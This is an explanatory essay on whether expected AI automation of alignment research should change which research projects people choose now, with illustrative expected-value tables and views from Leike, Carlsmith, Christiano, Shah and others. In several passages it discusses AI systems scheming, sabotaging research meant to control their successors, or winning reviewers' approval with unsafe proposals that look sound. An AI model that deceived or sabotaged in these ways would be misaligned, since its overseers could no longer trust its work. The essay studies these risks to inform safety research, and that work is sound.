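# Should the prospect of AI doing alignment research change what researchers work on today?

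## What does it mean to say that today's research choices stay the same?

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot check the work directly. Capabilities research, by contrast, makes AI systems more able, whatever people use them for. The worry behind alignment research is older than the field. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a machine a purpose should make sure it is the purpose they want.

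Until recently, humans did nearly all alignment research. AI systems now do part of it and may later do most of it, which raises the question of whether people choosing alignment projects this year should choose differently. One answer is no, because the best project today is the same whether people or AI systems finish the work. People can mean quite different things by that answer, and some are much easier to defend than others.

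### The work, and what it would mean for AI to do it

Empirical alignment research runs experiments on actual models. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a search for training methods that reduce ten failures public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattering the user, while leaving the model's general abilities largely intact. Conceptual work tries to clarify ideas. A standard example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. It has no benchmark, so other researchers judge a result mainly by reading it and thinking hard about it. Engineering work builds the tools that the other kinds of research depend on, such as software that runs an AI agent through thousands of trial tasks, records every action and flags the ones a person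 should review.

In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that much depends on how well people can judge each kind of work. Empirical alignment research looks to him like normal science, which people have a decent record of evaluating. He is less confident that people can judge conceptual research, where "humans think about it" is a fairly weak test. He hopes that AI can safely do huge amounts of the empirical work, and that some of this work will produce better ways of judging the rest.

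AI could do anywhere from a little of the research to nearly all of it. At a minimum, a researcher uses it as a tool, asking for some code and checking it. The researcher might also hand over a whole question with a measurable target, as Chen and colleagues did when they had AI systems propose both the training methods and the data. Handing over work is harder when nobody can state the target exactly. A task like "Find out how this model represents its goals" leaves the AI to judge what counts as progress. At the most, the AI chooses its own questions, does the work and decides which results to believe. Automated alignment research means alignment research in which AI systems do a large share of the work, from running experiments to choosing questions.

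The handover is the point at which people rely on AI systems for most alignment research without checking each step. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for a stricter condition, in which humans no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. A laboratory could reach the handover in the looser sense while its staff still audited samples of the output and stepped in when they found a problem.

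One danger at that point is scheming, in which an AI system deliberately hides its aims or sabotages work to pursue them. A scheming AI researcher might plant a flaw in a method meant to control its successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI agents that are not scheming could produce research that convinces people a badly misaligned system is safe, because systematic errors go undetected in tasks that are hard to supervise.

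### Leike's minimal viable product

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed what he called a minimal viable product for alignment on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In startups, a minimal viable product is the most basic version of a product that is still useful. Leike's version was an AI system just capable and safe enough to speed up alignment research. People would use this system to align more capable ones, so they would not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, which he suspected they might be unable to do.

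The system could be useful without outdoing the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. Leike also found it much easier to recognise a promising alignment idea than to come up with one, so people might pick the best of a hundred or even a million machine-made suggestions. At the time the field had more good projects than researchers, and a system like this would let an organisation get more research done by buying computing power. The system could help even if it were not fully aligned. It could do useful work without access to the open internet and without telling people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful.

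All this depends on people, perhaps with AI assistance, being able to recognise a good alignment proposal. Leike answered doubters that if people cannot recognise good proposals, those written by humans will face the same problem. He also conceded that a system that speeds up alignment research is probably close to one that speeds up capabilities research even more, because the daily work is so similar.

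In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team had four years to work out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

A plan like this calls into question the usual way of choosing a project. If people are going to solve alignment themselves, a researcher can ask what a full solution needs and which piece she could supply. Carlsmith used to ask a question of this kind, how hard alignment would be using human labour alone, but now believes it was the wrong one. Anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could also build a safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts, but the reverse may not hold, so the AI researcher is the nearer goal.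 If the goal changes, one would expect at least some projects to change too. Leike's suggestions for where to start included automated code-writing and a model trained on the alignment literature. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that working hard on alignment may itself be a great way to automate it, and much of the case for changing nothing rests on that idea.

### The same-either-way claim

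The same-either-way claim holds that the best research direction today does not depend on whether AI will later do much of the research. A research direction is the problem and approach a researcher chooses, not how much anyone spends on it or which tools they use. To make the claim more precise, we can compare two futures that are identical except that people finish the research in one and AI systems do most of it in the other. We can score each project a researcher could start now by how much starting it would improve the outcome in each future. The claim is true if the same project scores highest in both, even if the scores and the rest of the ranking differ widely.

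It matters that the two futures match in every respect other than automation. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that research which human effort could not make practical for decades is still worth doing when powerful AI is only years away, because AI could take up a half-finished agenda. If people had the same few years and no AI help, the decades-long project would be hopeless, so automation may well have changed the ranking. If people instead had all the decades they needed, the project would look sensible in both futures. But this second comparison changes how much time is available as well as who does the research, so it cannot show the effect of automation alone. Some of the appeal of the claim that today's choices stay the same probably comes from this looser comparison.

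Nobody seems to have published this claim explicitly, and it is best read as a reconstruction from arguments for similar positions. The discussion under Nesov's post comes closest to stating it. One commenter notes that the strategy works only if the approaches that are fruitful for people are also fruitful for AI, and calls this reasonable but not certain. Another disagrees, arguing that a researcher counting on AI labour should care more about whether laboratory leaders respect the agenda, since those leaders may decide what the AI workforce does. This commenter adds that such a researcher should put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort.

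The claim that today's research choices stay the same is easy to read too broadly. On the direction reading, automation doesn't change which project to choose. On the spending reading, it also doesn't change how much money and effort should go into alignment research now. On the blanket reading, it doesn't change any present decision, including how much to spend on the handover.

One researcher's choice shows how much these differ. Suppose she has funding for a year and two possible projects. In the first, on oversight, she would test whether a person with a weak AI assistant can catch a stronger model's mistakes. The second is on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Her funder could instead save the money to pay for AI labour later, or buy secure computers for AI researchers to work on. The scores below are illustrative.

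| Use of the money | Value if people finish the research | Value if AI does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| A year on the oversight project | 10 | 4 |
| A year on the interpretability project | 6 | 3 |
| Save it for AI labour later | 2 | 5 |
| Secure computers for AI researchers | 1 | 7 |

The direction reading is true of her, because oversight scores higher than interpretability in both columns. The spending reading is false. If people finish the research, a year of her work beats saving the money by 10 to 2, but if AI does most of it, saving wins by 5 to 4, because AI would soon have done much of her project anyway. The blanket reading is even further off, since the computers go from the worst use of the money to the best. The direction reading isn't true in general, though. If AI turned out to be especially quick at oversight research, the 4 might drop to a 2, and she should then switch to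 interpretability.

Several published arguments that sound like objections to the claim are really about spending. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* discusses the view that research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) can wait because aligned AI could do it later. It argues that, by the same reasoning, people should discount alignment research that they could delegate to AI.

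How steep that discount should be depends on how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a common assumption that alignment takes a fixed amount of research, R. People supply H, AI supplies A, and things go well if H + A is at least R. If A is enormous, another year of human work makes little difference. But if total progress is proportional to H × A, 10% more human groundwork gives 10% more progress however large A becomes. That is a strong reason to keep putting resources into human work now, but it helps a researcher choose between projects only if groundwork multiplies later progress more in some than in others.

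In a personal note from March 2026, David Demitri Africa says funders should stop paying for the capacity to run experiments, which AI is quickly making cheap, and instead back senior researchers with good judgement about which questions matter. A funder could accept all of that and still think the same problem is the most important one to work on.

Preparatory work is work done now so that AI systems can later do alignment research productively and people can trust them with it. Some of it is also a research direction. Buying computers for AI researchers is not, but working out how to tell whether an AI-written safety argument is sound is. Leaving out such projects would make the claim too easy to defend, so they belong on the list of directions a researcher could choose. They may well be where the direction reading is weakest. The arguments that follow are mainly about that reading.

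### Expecting automation and still changing little

Someone can expect AI to fully automate alignment research within two years and still believe that today's research choices stay the same, because the claim is about what automation implies for current work, not whether it will happen. Rohin Shah, who heads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, takes a position close to this in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He expects that AI able to greatly speed up capabilities research could speed up alignment research in much the same way, provided companies spend the computing power on it, because the alignment work he means closely resembles ordinary machine learning research. Yet he sees little need to prepare now. He argues that nobody knows what that period will look like, and that it is far more efficient to work on other things today and adapt when the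 time comes.

He gives an example of preparation becoming outdated, though he uses it to make a point about companies binding themselves in advance. Two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment papers to a model's training data to make the model better at helping with alignment research. By the interview, opinion had shifted almost to the opposite view, that such material should be filtered out.

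Shah's view is broader than the direction reading because it also covers preparation, but narrower because he never says projects would rank the same in both futures. His employer, Google DeepMind, has a similar view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which the company published, includes the background assumption that AI could automate research and development and so set off accelerating growth. The Decoder reported that the company nevertheless treats automated alignment research as a supporting tool, and contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to make it central.

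Automation can be important even if the claim is true. It could determine whether alignment research keeps pace with capabilities research, or which skills a student should learn, without changing a researcher's top priority. Shah himself worries that governance, the rules and institutions around AI, may not speed up along with the technical work, partly because the people who do it may not want to use AI for it. He says speeding up governance is one of two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

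## Why might the best research today be the same either way?

Four arguments make the strongest case that the best research today is the same whether or not AI will do alignment research later. People tend to conflate them, but they have different premises and different flaws. The first compares AI systems with the human successors every researcher already has. The second considers what an AI doing research would need before anyone could rely on it. The third considers the futures in which today's choices matter at all. The fourth comes from Paul Christiano, who expected AI to help a great deal but still gave reasons for starting early.

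### Succession

Few researchers finish the problems they start on. A doctoral student studying a disease expects more scientists, with better instruments, to continue the work after her. She tries to choose a project they can build on, whoever they turn out to be. On the succession argument, AI systems are just the next and largest group of successors.

Much of a project's value may lie in what it lets others do next, and AI systems could build on the same things as people, such as clear problem statements, working code and results that hold up. If both are true, it isn't obvious why a researcher choosing a project today should care whether people or AI systems will continue the work.

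Leike wrote in his 2022 proposal, *Alignment MVP*, that it ultimately shouldn't matter whether people reach a solution by hand or through automation. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith described the work of automated researchers as equivalent to more human labour. He adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the research would go much faster.

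These remarks are about whether automation is a good plan, but extra labour can help a plan and still change the order of its projects. For example, a historian who learns that a thousand assistants will arrive next year may well stop transcribing letters and start working out which archives matter, even though the assistants are all human.

The weakest premise is that AI systems would be the same kind of successor as human students. A student can take up an unfashionable idea because she likes it, whereas lab leaders may decide what AI systems work on. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* raises this difference and concludes that researchers counting on AI labour should put much of their effort into gaining credibility and building a widely agreed account of how their work would help.

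Human successors are also mostly trying to get things right. *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's proposal, includes the point that proposals written by people may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking safe while being unsafe. One commenter illustrated the difference with made-up numbers. Suppose 2<sup>200</sup> possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer and only 2<sup>100</sup> of them would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have one chance in 2<sup>100</sup> of working, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. People do far better than random because they are looking for the truth, which limits them to a small set of mostly sound proposals. An AI system trained only to win reviewers' approval would not have this advantage.

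Others in the discussion objected that, by the same count, human work would seem to fail too. One suggested imagining that we delegate to a sociopathic human expert, who could easily fool a quick review. But if the review is long and well-informed critics point out holes, the expert may soon find it easier to do good work than to fake it. Another commenter thought the problem would be no worse than it is now if the AI learned by imitating existing alignment research rather than by seeking approval.

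These replies make the problem look manageable, but people would have to arrange the long reviews and choose the training method carefully. A researcher who leaves her work to human colleagues can largely assume their good faith, but if she leaves it to AI systems, somebody first has to make sure they will act in good faith. That might be a better project than the one she had in mind.

### Overlap

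According to the overlap argument, all this is true and is a reason to carry on as before. Before people can rely on an AI to do research, they need to know that it isn't scheming and that it reports its results honestly, and they need a way to judge its work. Alignment researchers were already studying these problems. So for now, people who expect AI to finish the research seem to have much the same list of problems to work on as people who expect to finish it themselves.

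*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a good idea of what is on the list. Deferring here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. For this to go well, the systems must not be scheming, and they must be aligned and capable enough to align the next generation, gain more time for alignment and make sound strategic choices.

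Another example comes from *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, which discusses the worry that AI trained on human judgements will be no better than those judgements. In 2021, people could not tell whether Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic researcher, was right about how abruptly AI would advance. AI systems could produce equally reasonable arguments that leave everyone just as unsure. The paper suggests training AI systems to improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers do, and then to report what they find as faithfully as top human experts would. Getting AI to report faithfully is a standard alignment problem, because people would want an honest AI whatever job they gave it.

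The overlap is weaker for research aimed directly at superintelligence. If people had to do all the research themselves, they would eventually have to align systems far more capable than they are. Carlsmith lists reasons to expect this to be harder than aligning less capable systems. Superintelligent systems seem more likely to scheme, better able to corrupt the evidence from behavioural tests and from tools for looking inside models, and harder for people to supervise. They could also find strategies nobody had thought of. Someone who expects AI to take over the research can leave much of this problem to the AI and concentrate on systems at about the level of human experts. Redwood Research thinks it is safest to defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability the work requires. A theory of how to align a superintelligence could therefore be a low priority for researchers who expect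 AI to take over, even if it would be their top priority otherwise.

A defender of the claim can reply that people working without AI help would also have to make expert-level systems safe before building anything stronger. This seems right for experiments on models that exist now or will exist soon. It is much less convincing for theoretical work that might take so long that it would have to start well before the systems it was meant for existed.

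Some problems also matter mainly because AI will do the research. According to a commenter in the discussion of Leike's proposal, the plan requires people to build models that can do alignment research without being dangerous, and to align them well enough to get useful work out of them. People must do this before anyone builds a dangerous model that would take more alignment progress to make safe. The research models must then have enough time, or work fast enough, to add at least as much progress as the field had made up to that date. Researchers could usefully study whether this last condition holds by measuring how quickly AI makes progress on different alignment problems. There would be little reason to run this study if people were going to finish the research themselves.

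The argument is therefore more useful for choosing between, say, two ways of detecting deception in current models than for deciding whether to work on current models at all.

### Leverage

The leverage argument is that if AI is going to solve alignment whatever anyone does now, today's research choices make almost no difference. They matter only if AI doesn't solve it, so a researcher should choose as if people will have to finish the job, which is how she would have chosen without the prospect of AI help. This argument doesn't depend on AI researchers resembling human ones.

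In a comment on *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, one reader said they already discount the value of alignment work because AI may do it later. That discount doesn't have to change how projects rank against each other. If every project is worth nothing in some future, that future gives no reason to prefer one project over another, however likely it is.

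The argument allows for only two futures, but a third is possible. AI might succeed at alignment research only if people have prepared for it, for instance by learning to catch flawed research or working out how to train honest AI researchers. In that case, AI would do most of the research, but today's choices would still matter a great deal.

An invented example shows how much this can change. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI solves alignment with or without preparation, a 30% chance that it never helps in time, and a 30% chance that it succeeds only with preparation. Project A works directly on part of the alignment problem. It adds two percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if AI never helps in time, and nothing otherwise. Project B develops ways of checking AI-written safety arguments. It adds one point if AI never helps in time and five if AI needs preparation. Someone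 following the leverage argument would choose A, because it adds more than B if AI never helps in time. But across all three futures, A adds an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, while B adds 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.8.

B wins by a wide margin, and it would still win if preparation were much less likely to matter. If the chance that AI never helps stays at 30%, B wins as long as the chance that AI succeeds only with preparation is above 6%. The argument holds only if a future where AI needs that preparation is very unlikely, or if projects like B would do little good in it.

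Neither assumption seems safe. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* predicts that AI will become useful for alignment at around the same time as it gets better at capabilities research. By the time AI can make alignment research more than three times as fast, superintelligence would be only months or years away, unless people deliberately slowed down. The essay concludes that what would happen then is very uncertain, and that automated research might prevent disaster even in a tense race. An outcome that uncertain could easily depend on what people had ready at the start.

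People in the 2022 discussion of Leike's proposal were divided too. One gave about even odds that AI would surpass people at AI development before it surpassed them at alignment. Another gave around 30% to the view that alignment work will have the most leverage once models can do it, so people should now focus on making the most of that moment. A third found it plausible that AI would help and plausible that it wouldn't, and sensibly concluded that people should work on alignment and also prepare to use AI for it.

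The replies to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* show how preparing for AI help could change what one researcher works on. Suppose she wants AI to solve her favourite problem, X. She could study X herself, so that she can later guide AI systems as a supervisor guides doctoral students. Or she could work on overseeing AI, so that people can use more capable models without raising the chance of catastrophe. One commenter expects work on oversight to do more for X, and points out that it would also help with everyone else's favourite problem. Another objects that nobody knows how to measure the chance of catastrophe, and that learning how would take the kind of fundamental progress that comes from studying problems like X.

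If the first commenter is right, someone who cares only about X should stop working on X. The leverage argument can't rule this out, because it justifies ignoring only futures in which nothing we do matters, and our work would still matter in a future where AI needs preparation. So the direction reading holds only if the best preparation is the same research people would have done anyway, and Christiano gives a reason to think it might be.

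### Christiano's 2022 comment

In a comment on Leike's proposal, Christiano agreed with much of it. He called building weak AI systems that help with alignment extremely important, and said they were a significant part of his optimism and a major reason his own work might not matter in the long run. But he thought delegation could fail in many ways, and he gave four reasons for doing alignment research in advance.

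AI might be comparatively bad at alignment. In the extreme case, AI systems would become catastrophically dangerous before they could solve the problem. Christiano thought it more likely that they would be worse at some parts of the work, so human effort would still matter even if AI did most of the research.

Progress might also be hard to recognise. People who have become good at alignment research are more likely to know what to look for, and so to be able to train AI systems to do it. Participants in the discussion compared this with cryptography. One thought it was clearly easier to recognise a good cipher than to invent one. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning what makes a cipher good, including finding the attacks it would have to withstand. Both could be right, since recognising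 a good cipher may be easier only because people spent so long learning how. If alignment is similar, most of the work is in learning to recognise good alignment research.

Christiano's third reason was that some steps in the research may have to wait for others, which could make it hard to expand the work quickly. Early results could also make larger investments possible later. Finally, alignment might prove impossible to solve. Finding this out early, and understanding why, would give people more time to avoid dangerous kinds of AI altogether or to invest in desperate alternatives.

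These are good reasons to do research now, but most of them favour some projects over others. If AI will be worse at certain parts of alignment, people should work more on those parts. If some work has to happen in sequence, they should start on the longest sequences. The possibility that alignment is unsolvable seems to be the only reason that supports much the same research whether people or AI do the rest, because people would want to know early in either case.

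The reasons also apply well beyond alignment. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* uses two of them, the value of practice and of learning early how hard the problem is, to defend human work on s-risks. If they support early work on almost any hard problem people hope to delegate, they can't help much in choosing which problem to work on.

Christiano says in a comment that the best argument for people doing alignment research themselves is that, if alignment is the most important task to automate, "just working a ton on alignment is a great way to automate it." Someone who spends a year testing how to detect deception produces examples of the work, finds out which results hold up and gets better at telling good research from bad, all of which would help anyone training an AI to do the same job.

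Christiano thought people should change what they were doing and spend quite a significant fraction of their time on automating alignment research. He thought that making sure early AI systems produce good alignment research was comparably important to doing the research, and that language models had become good enough for people to work on this directly.

This counts heavily against the blanket reading, on which the prospect of automation changes no present decision. Christiano thinks people should spend a good deal of time preparing AI to do the research, and there would be almost no reason to do that if people were going to finish the research themselves. The spending reading also fails if it covers how people divide their effort between doing the research and preparing AI to do it.

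The direction reading is harder to refute this way. Christiano was talking about how to divide effort, and a researcher could reasonably stay on her current project if it is also the best way she can help automation. But working on a problem is not always the best way to automate it. A chess master could help build a chess program by playing many games, but at some point designing a way to score positions might be more useful.

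### Shlegeris and Byrnes

In another exchange in 2022, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that the right choice of project depends on how gradually AI advances toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. If AGI arrives suddenly, he said, the danger will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, and people worried about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research. They can treat alignment like any other technical problem and try to solve it.

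If progress is gradual, many alignment problems will appear first in ordinary commercial systems, and companies will put a lot of work into solving them. Shlegeris thought that people worried about catastrophe would then in effect be collaborating with a larger number of later researchers, who might be less cautious or plan less far ahead, so they should try to predict what those researchers would do anyway and work on the rest. For example, he had come to think that companies would obviously use their existing models to help evaluate new ones. On this view, the people who had proposed such methods were mostly working out how far an obvious idea could go.

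His later researchers were people, which is awkward for the succession argument. Even if every successor is human, it matters who they are and what they are likely to do without prompting. Replacing people with AI systems could again change what the successors are likely to do.

One commenter replied that gradual progress might not make the danger much more obvious, because companies fix the failures customers can see and end up training systems to hide the rest. Shlegeris expected users to notice slight misalignment, as many had noticed that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks. If the commenter is right, the remaining work would mostly be on failures that users can't see.

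Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like the human brain, partly agreed with Shlegeris, but thought that trying to solve the technical problem would be extremely valuable even if everyone were certain that progress would be gradual. He pointed out that if AI takes N years to become dangerous and safety research takes N + 1, the research will finish too late, however large N is. Adding more researchers later may not help, because some of the research takes calendar time.

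He also thought that early results could change which kind of AI people build. If someone could prove that AGI built with current methods can never be safe, it would be far better to have the proof now than in five years, because everyone with a supercomputer would have to accept it, and scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Byrnes makes the same case at greater length in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* He grants that much safety work can't be done until people know more about how AGI will be designed, but argues that researchers should still do what they can now, because those who follow whatever looks promising only take everyone down the same path a little faster.

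Byrnes gives good reasons for not waiting, and most of them would hold whether people or AI systems did the later research. AI might find the proof sooner, for instance, but people would still need persuading. His reasons are weaker evidence that Shlegeris was wrong about how to choose a project. They are reasons to choose research that could redirect AI development or that needs a long time to win people over, and a researcher can look for such projects while also asking what others will do without her.

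## When does a later speed-up change which project is best?

Whether a researcher should choose a different project depends on how likely she thinks AI is to take over the work and on what each project would be worth if it did. Simple algebra shows when she can ignore that likelihood. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

### The expected-value condition

Let p be the chance that trustworthy AI researchers arrive in time to do most of the remaining alignment research. Each project has a value a if they don't arrive and b if they do. Its expected value is then

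(1 − p)a + pb.

People usually compare options under uncertainty by their expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given the act.

Suppose an empirical project, such as testing a new training method on current models, has a = 10 and b = 2. It loses most of its value if AI researchers arrive, because they could soon run the same tests. Preparatory work has a = 6 and b = 7. The two are equally good when 10 − 8p = 6 + p, so p = 4/9, or about 44%. Someone who thinks p is 30% should choose the empirical project, and someone who thinks it is 60% should choose preparatory work.

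A third project, on detecting deception, has a = 12 and b = 9. It is worth more than either of the other two in both cases, so it is the best choice whatever p is. If these are the only three projects open to a researcher, the same-either-way claim is true for her, and she doesn't need to estimate p. More generally, a project is best for every p only if it is at least as good as each of its rivals in both cases. Decision theorists say such an option dominates the others.

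When no project is dominant, a researcher who is unsure about automation might do best with a project that she would reject if she were sure either way. Suppose she has a compromise project with a = 9 and b = 6 instead of the deception project. It comes second in both cases, but it has the highest expected value whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.75.

| Project | a | b | Expected value at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
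|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Preparatory | 6 | 7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Compromise | 9 | 6 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Deception | 12 | 9 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Disagreement about p may still not matter much in practice. If she is choosing only between the empirical and preparatory projects, she should pick the empirical one whether she thinks p is 10% or 40%. But the threshold depends heavily on values that are hard to estimate. If preparatory work were worth 4 rather than 7 when AI researchers arrive, it would still beat the empirical project in that case, but the threshold for choosing it would rise from 4/9 to 2/3.

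### When the choice changes the odds

The deception project dominates preparatory work, but for a researcher who could do either, this settles which she should choose only if her choice has no effect on p.

Another entry in the same encyclopedia, *Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the mistake with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

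The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case. For a student, passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%, it has an expected value of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

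Dominance is therefore a safe guide only if the cases are independent of the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether independence requires only that the choice not influence which case comes about, or also that it not be evidence about which case comes about. The disagreement doesn't matter here, because preparatory work could make trustworthy AI researchers more likely, which would violate both requirements.

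Suppose p starts at 0.5, so that preparatory work is worth 6.5 and the deception project 10.5. Suppose also that preparatory work raises p to 0.55, and that a world with trustworthy AI researchers is worth 100 more than a world without them. The extra 0.05 of probability is worth 5. Preparatory work is also worth slightly more in a world with trustworthy AI researchers, so the higher probability adds another 0.05. This brings the total value of preparatory work to 11.55, which is more than the deception project's 10.5.

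The 100 didn't affect which project was best before, because with p fixed at 0.5 it added 50 to the value of every project. It matters only when projects change p by different amounts.

Dominance reasoning becomes safe again if we divide the futures in a way that her choice can't affect. The philosopher David Lewis based a version of causal decision theory on this idea. His possibilities specify how the things a person cares about depend on what she does. There are three such possibilities here, the same ones that counted against the leverage argument.

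| Project | AI researchers never arrive in time (45%) | They arrive only with preparation (5%) | They arrive either way (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | 6 | 107 | 7 | 11.55 |
| Deception | 12 | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |

The deception project no longer dominates, because it does far worse in the middle column. That column has only a 5% chance, but the difference there is large enough to determine which project is best.

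Preparatory work needs to raise p by just under four percentage points to match the deception project. One researcher is very unlikely to raise it that much, but she is also unlikely to produce a project worth 12, which is more than a tenth of the difference in value between the two worlds. If the value of every project and the increase in p were all a hundred times smaller, preparatory work would still be better by about the same proportion. The comparison depends on how much a project raises p relative to how much good it does directly.

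The deception project might raise p too. If it raised p by two points, it would be worth 12.44 and would again be the best choice, though a little over one point would be enough. This quantifies Christiano's suggestion that working hard on alignment is itself a great way to automate it. Preparatory work is the better choice only if it raises p by quite a bit more than ordinary alignment research does.

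It is hard to say how much people can change p. Carlsmith finds it plausible that attempts to automate alignment research safely will fail, but thinks people can do a lot to improve the odds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers a complete handover of the research to AI, in which building the last automated alignment researcher would be humans' final alignment work. Once people start a process of self-improvement and step back, the system they started with is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. The paper allows one possible exception, if the AI could simulate people faithfully enough to keep getting something like human input.

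If that is right, people have to do all they can to raise p before they step back, though not necessarily this year. Shah thinks it is far more efficient to adapt when the time comes, which suggests that preparatory work done now would raise p very little. Both views could be right if the most useful preparation happens late. That would favour working on the deception project now and switching later, a switch that a single value of p can't represent.

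### Adding and multiplying

The examples so far give each project a single value for the case where AI researchers arrive. But that value also depends on the speed-up, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than with humans alone. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two models, and how the value changes with the speed-up depends on which is closer to the truth.

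On the additive model, a 100-fold speed-up lets AI do a year of human work in 3.65 days, so someone who spends this year on the work saves less than four days later. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks reasoning like this is why people often say that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI can do much of it. He suspects that people who say this are short of ideas, but he grants that the reasoning has some logic. He sees the same assumption in many people who want to pause AI development to give alignment research more time, since a limited pause is most useful if research will go faster later.

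On the multiplicative model, anything human experts learn now about supervising and judging the work makes all later labour more productive. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that what researchers learn today would be worth ten times as much at crunch time, though ten is probably a round number. He adds that people should think now about very ambitious ideas, which the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

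Suppose AI will later do the equivalent of 500 researcher-years of work. A person who spends a year doing the same kind of work adds one year to that. If she instead spends the year improving the direction of the later work, and so raises its output by 1%, she adds the equivalent of five years. Her direct work adds one year however much AI does later, so the 1% improvement is the better choice only if AI will do more than 100 researcher-years of work. The improvement would add 50 years if AI did 5,000 researcher-years of work, but only half a year if it did 50.

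A later speed-up can change which project is best when one project mainly adds results and the other mainly improves later research. If both projects improve later research, one by 1% and the other by 2%, the second is better however much AI labour arrives. If both only add results, and AI speeds them up equally, their ranking also stays the same. The claim that the best project is the same with or without a speed-up is therefore much safer for projects of a similar kind than for the whole field.

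Many projects both produce results now and improve later research. Suppose a study of deception produces a year's worth of results and also improves later research by 0.5%. With 500 later researcher-years, it is worth 3.5 years, less than the five from a project that only improves later research, by 1%. But that second project now needs more than 200 later researcher-years to be the better choice, rather than 100. The more people learn about directing AI from ordinary research, the larger the speed-up has to be before they should switch.

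Work on direction can also make the direction worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that whole fields have spent huge effort on unproductive hypotheses. For instance, many nineteenth-century physicists accepted, with little evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. If a year of work on direction is as likely to lower later output by 1% as to raise it by 1%, it is worth nothing on average. With 500 later researcher-years, it needs a better than 60% chance of helping to be worth more than a year of direct work. The paper argues that alignment researchers can't safely learn from their mistakes by deploying a misaligned AI and watching what happens, so they may find it hard to know whether their chance of helping is that high.

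People might not direct the research for very long, either. The commenter who preferred work on oversight to studying X also predicts that a shortage of good human supervisors won't delay the research for long. If AI begins to set its own direction after the first 100 researcher-years, and people's earlier improvements stop mattering then, a 1% improvement is worth only one researcher-year. It would be no better than direct work, even if another 400 researcher-years followed.

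### Between the two models

Real research is likely to fall somewhere in between. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI could speed up capabilities research. It argues that whether a shortage of one input limits progress depends on how complementary the inputs are, or roughly how much each needs the others to be useful. A shortage of human labour could slow progress if AI can do only some parts of the research, for example because it lacks the taste to tell which ideas are worth trying.

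The same could be true of alignment research. Suppose a project takes people twelve months: nine to run experiments and three to choose the question and work out what the results mean. If AI makes the experiments 100 times faster and does nothing for the rest, the project takes about 3.1 months, which is less than four times faster. Making the experiments 1,000 times faster would barely shorten it further. Halving the other three months instead would cut the project to about 1.6 months and almost double the overall speed-up.

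Economists describe this kind of difference with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. On the additive model, if people supply 50 researcher-years and AI supplies 450, the elasticity of total progress with respect to human work is 0.1, and it falls as AI supplies more. On the multiplicative model, it stays at 1. In the twelve-month example, human judgement becomes more important as the experiments get faster, because it takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

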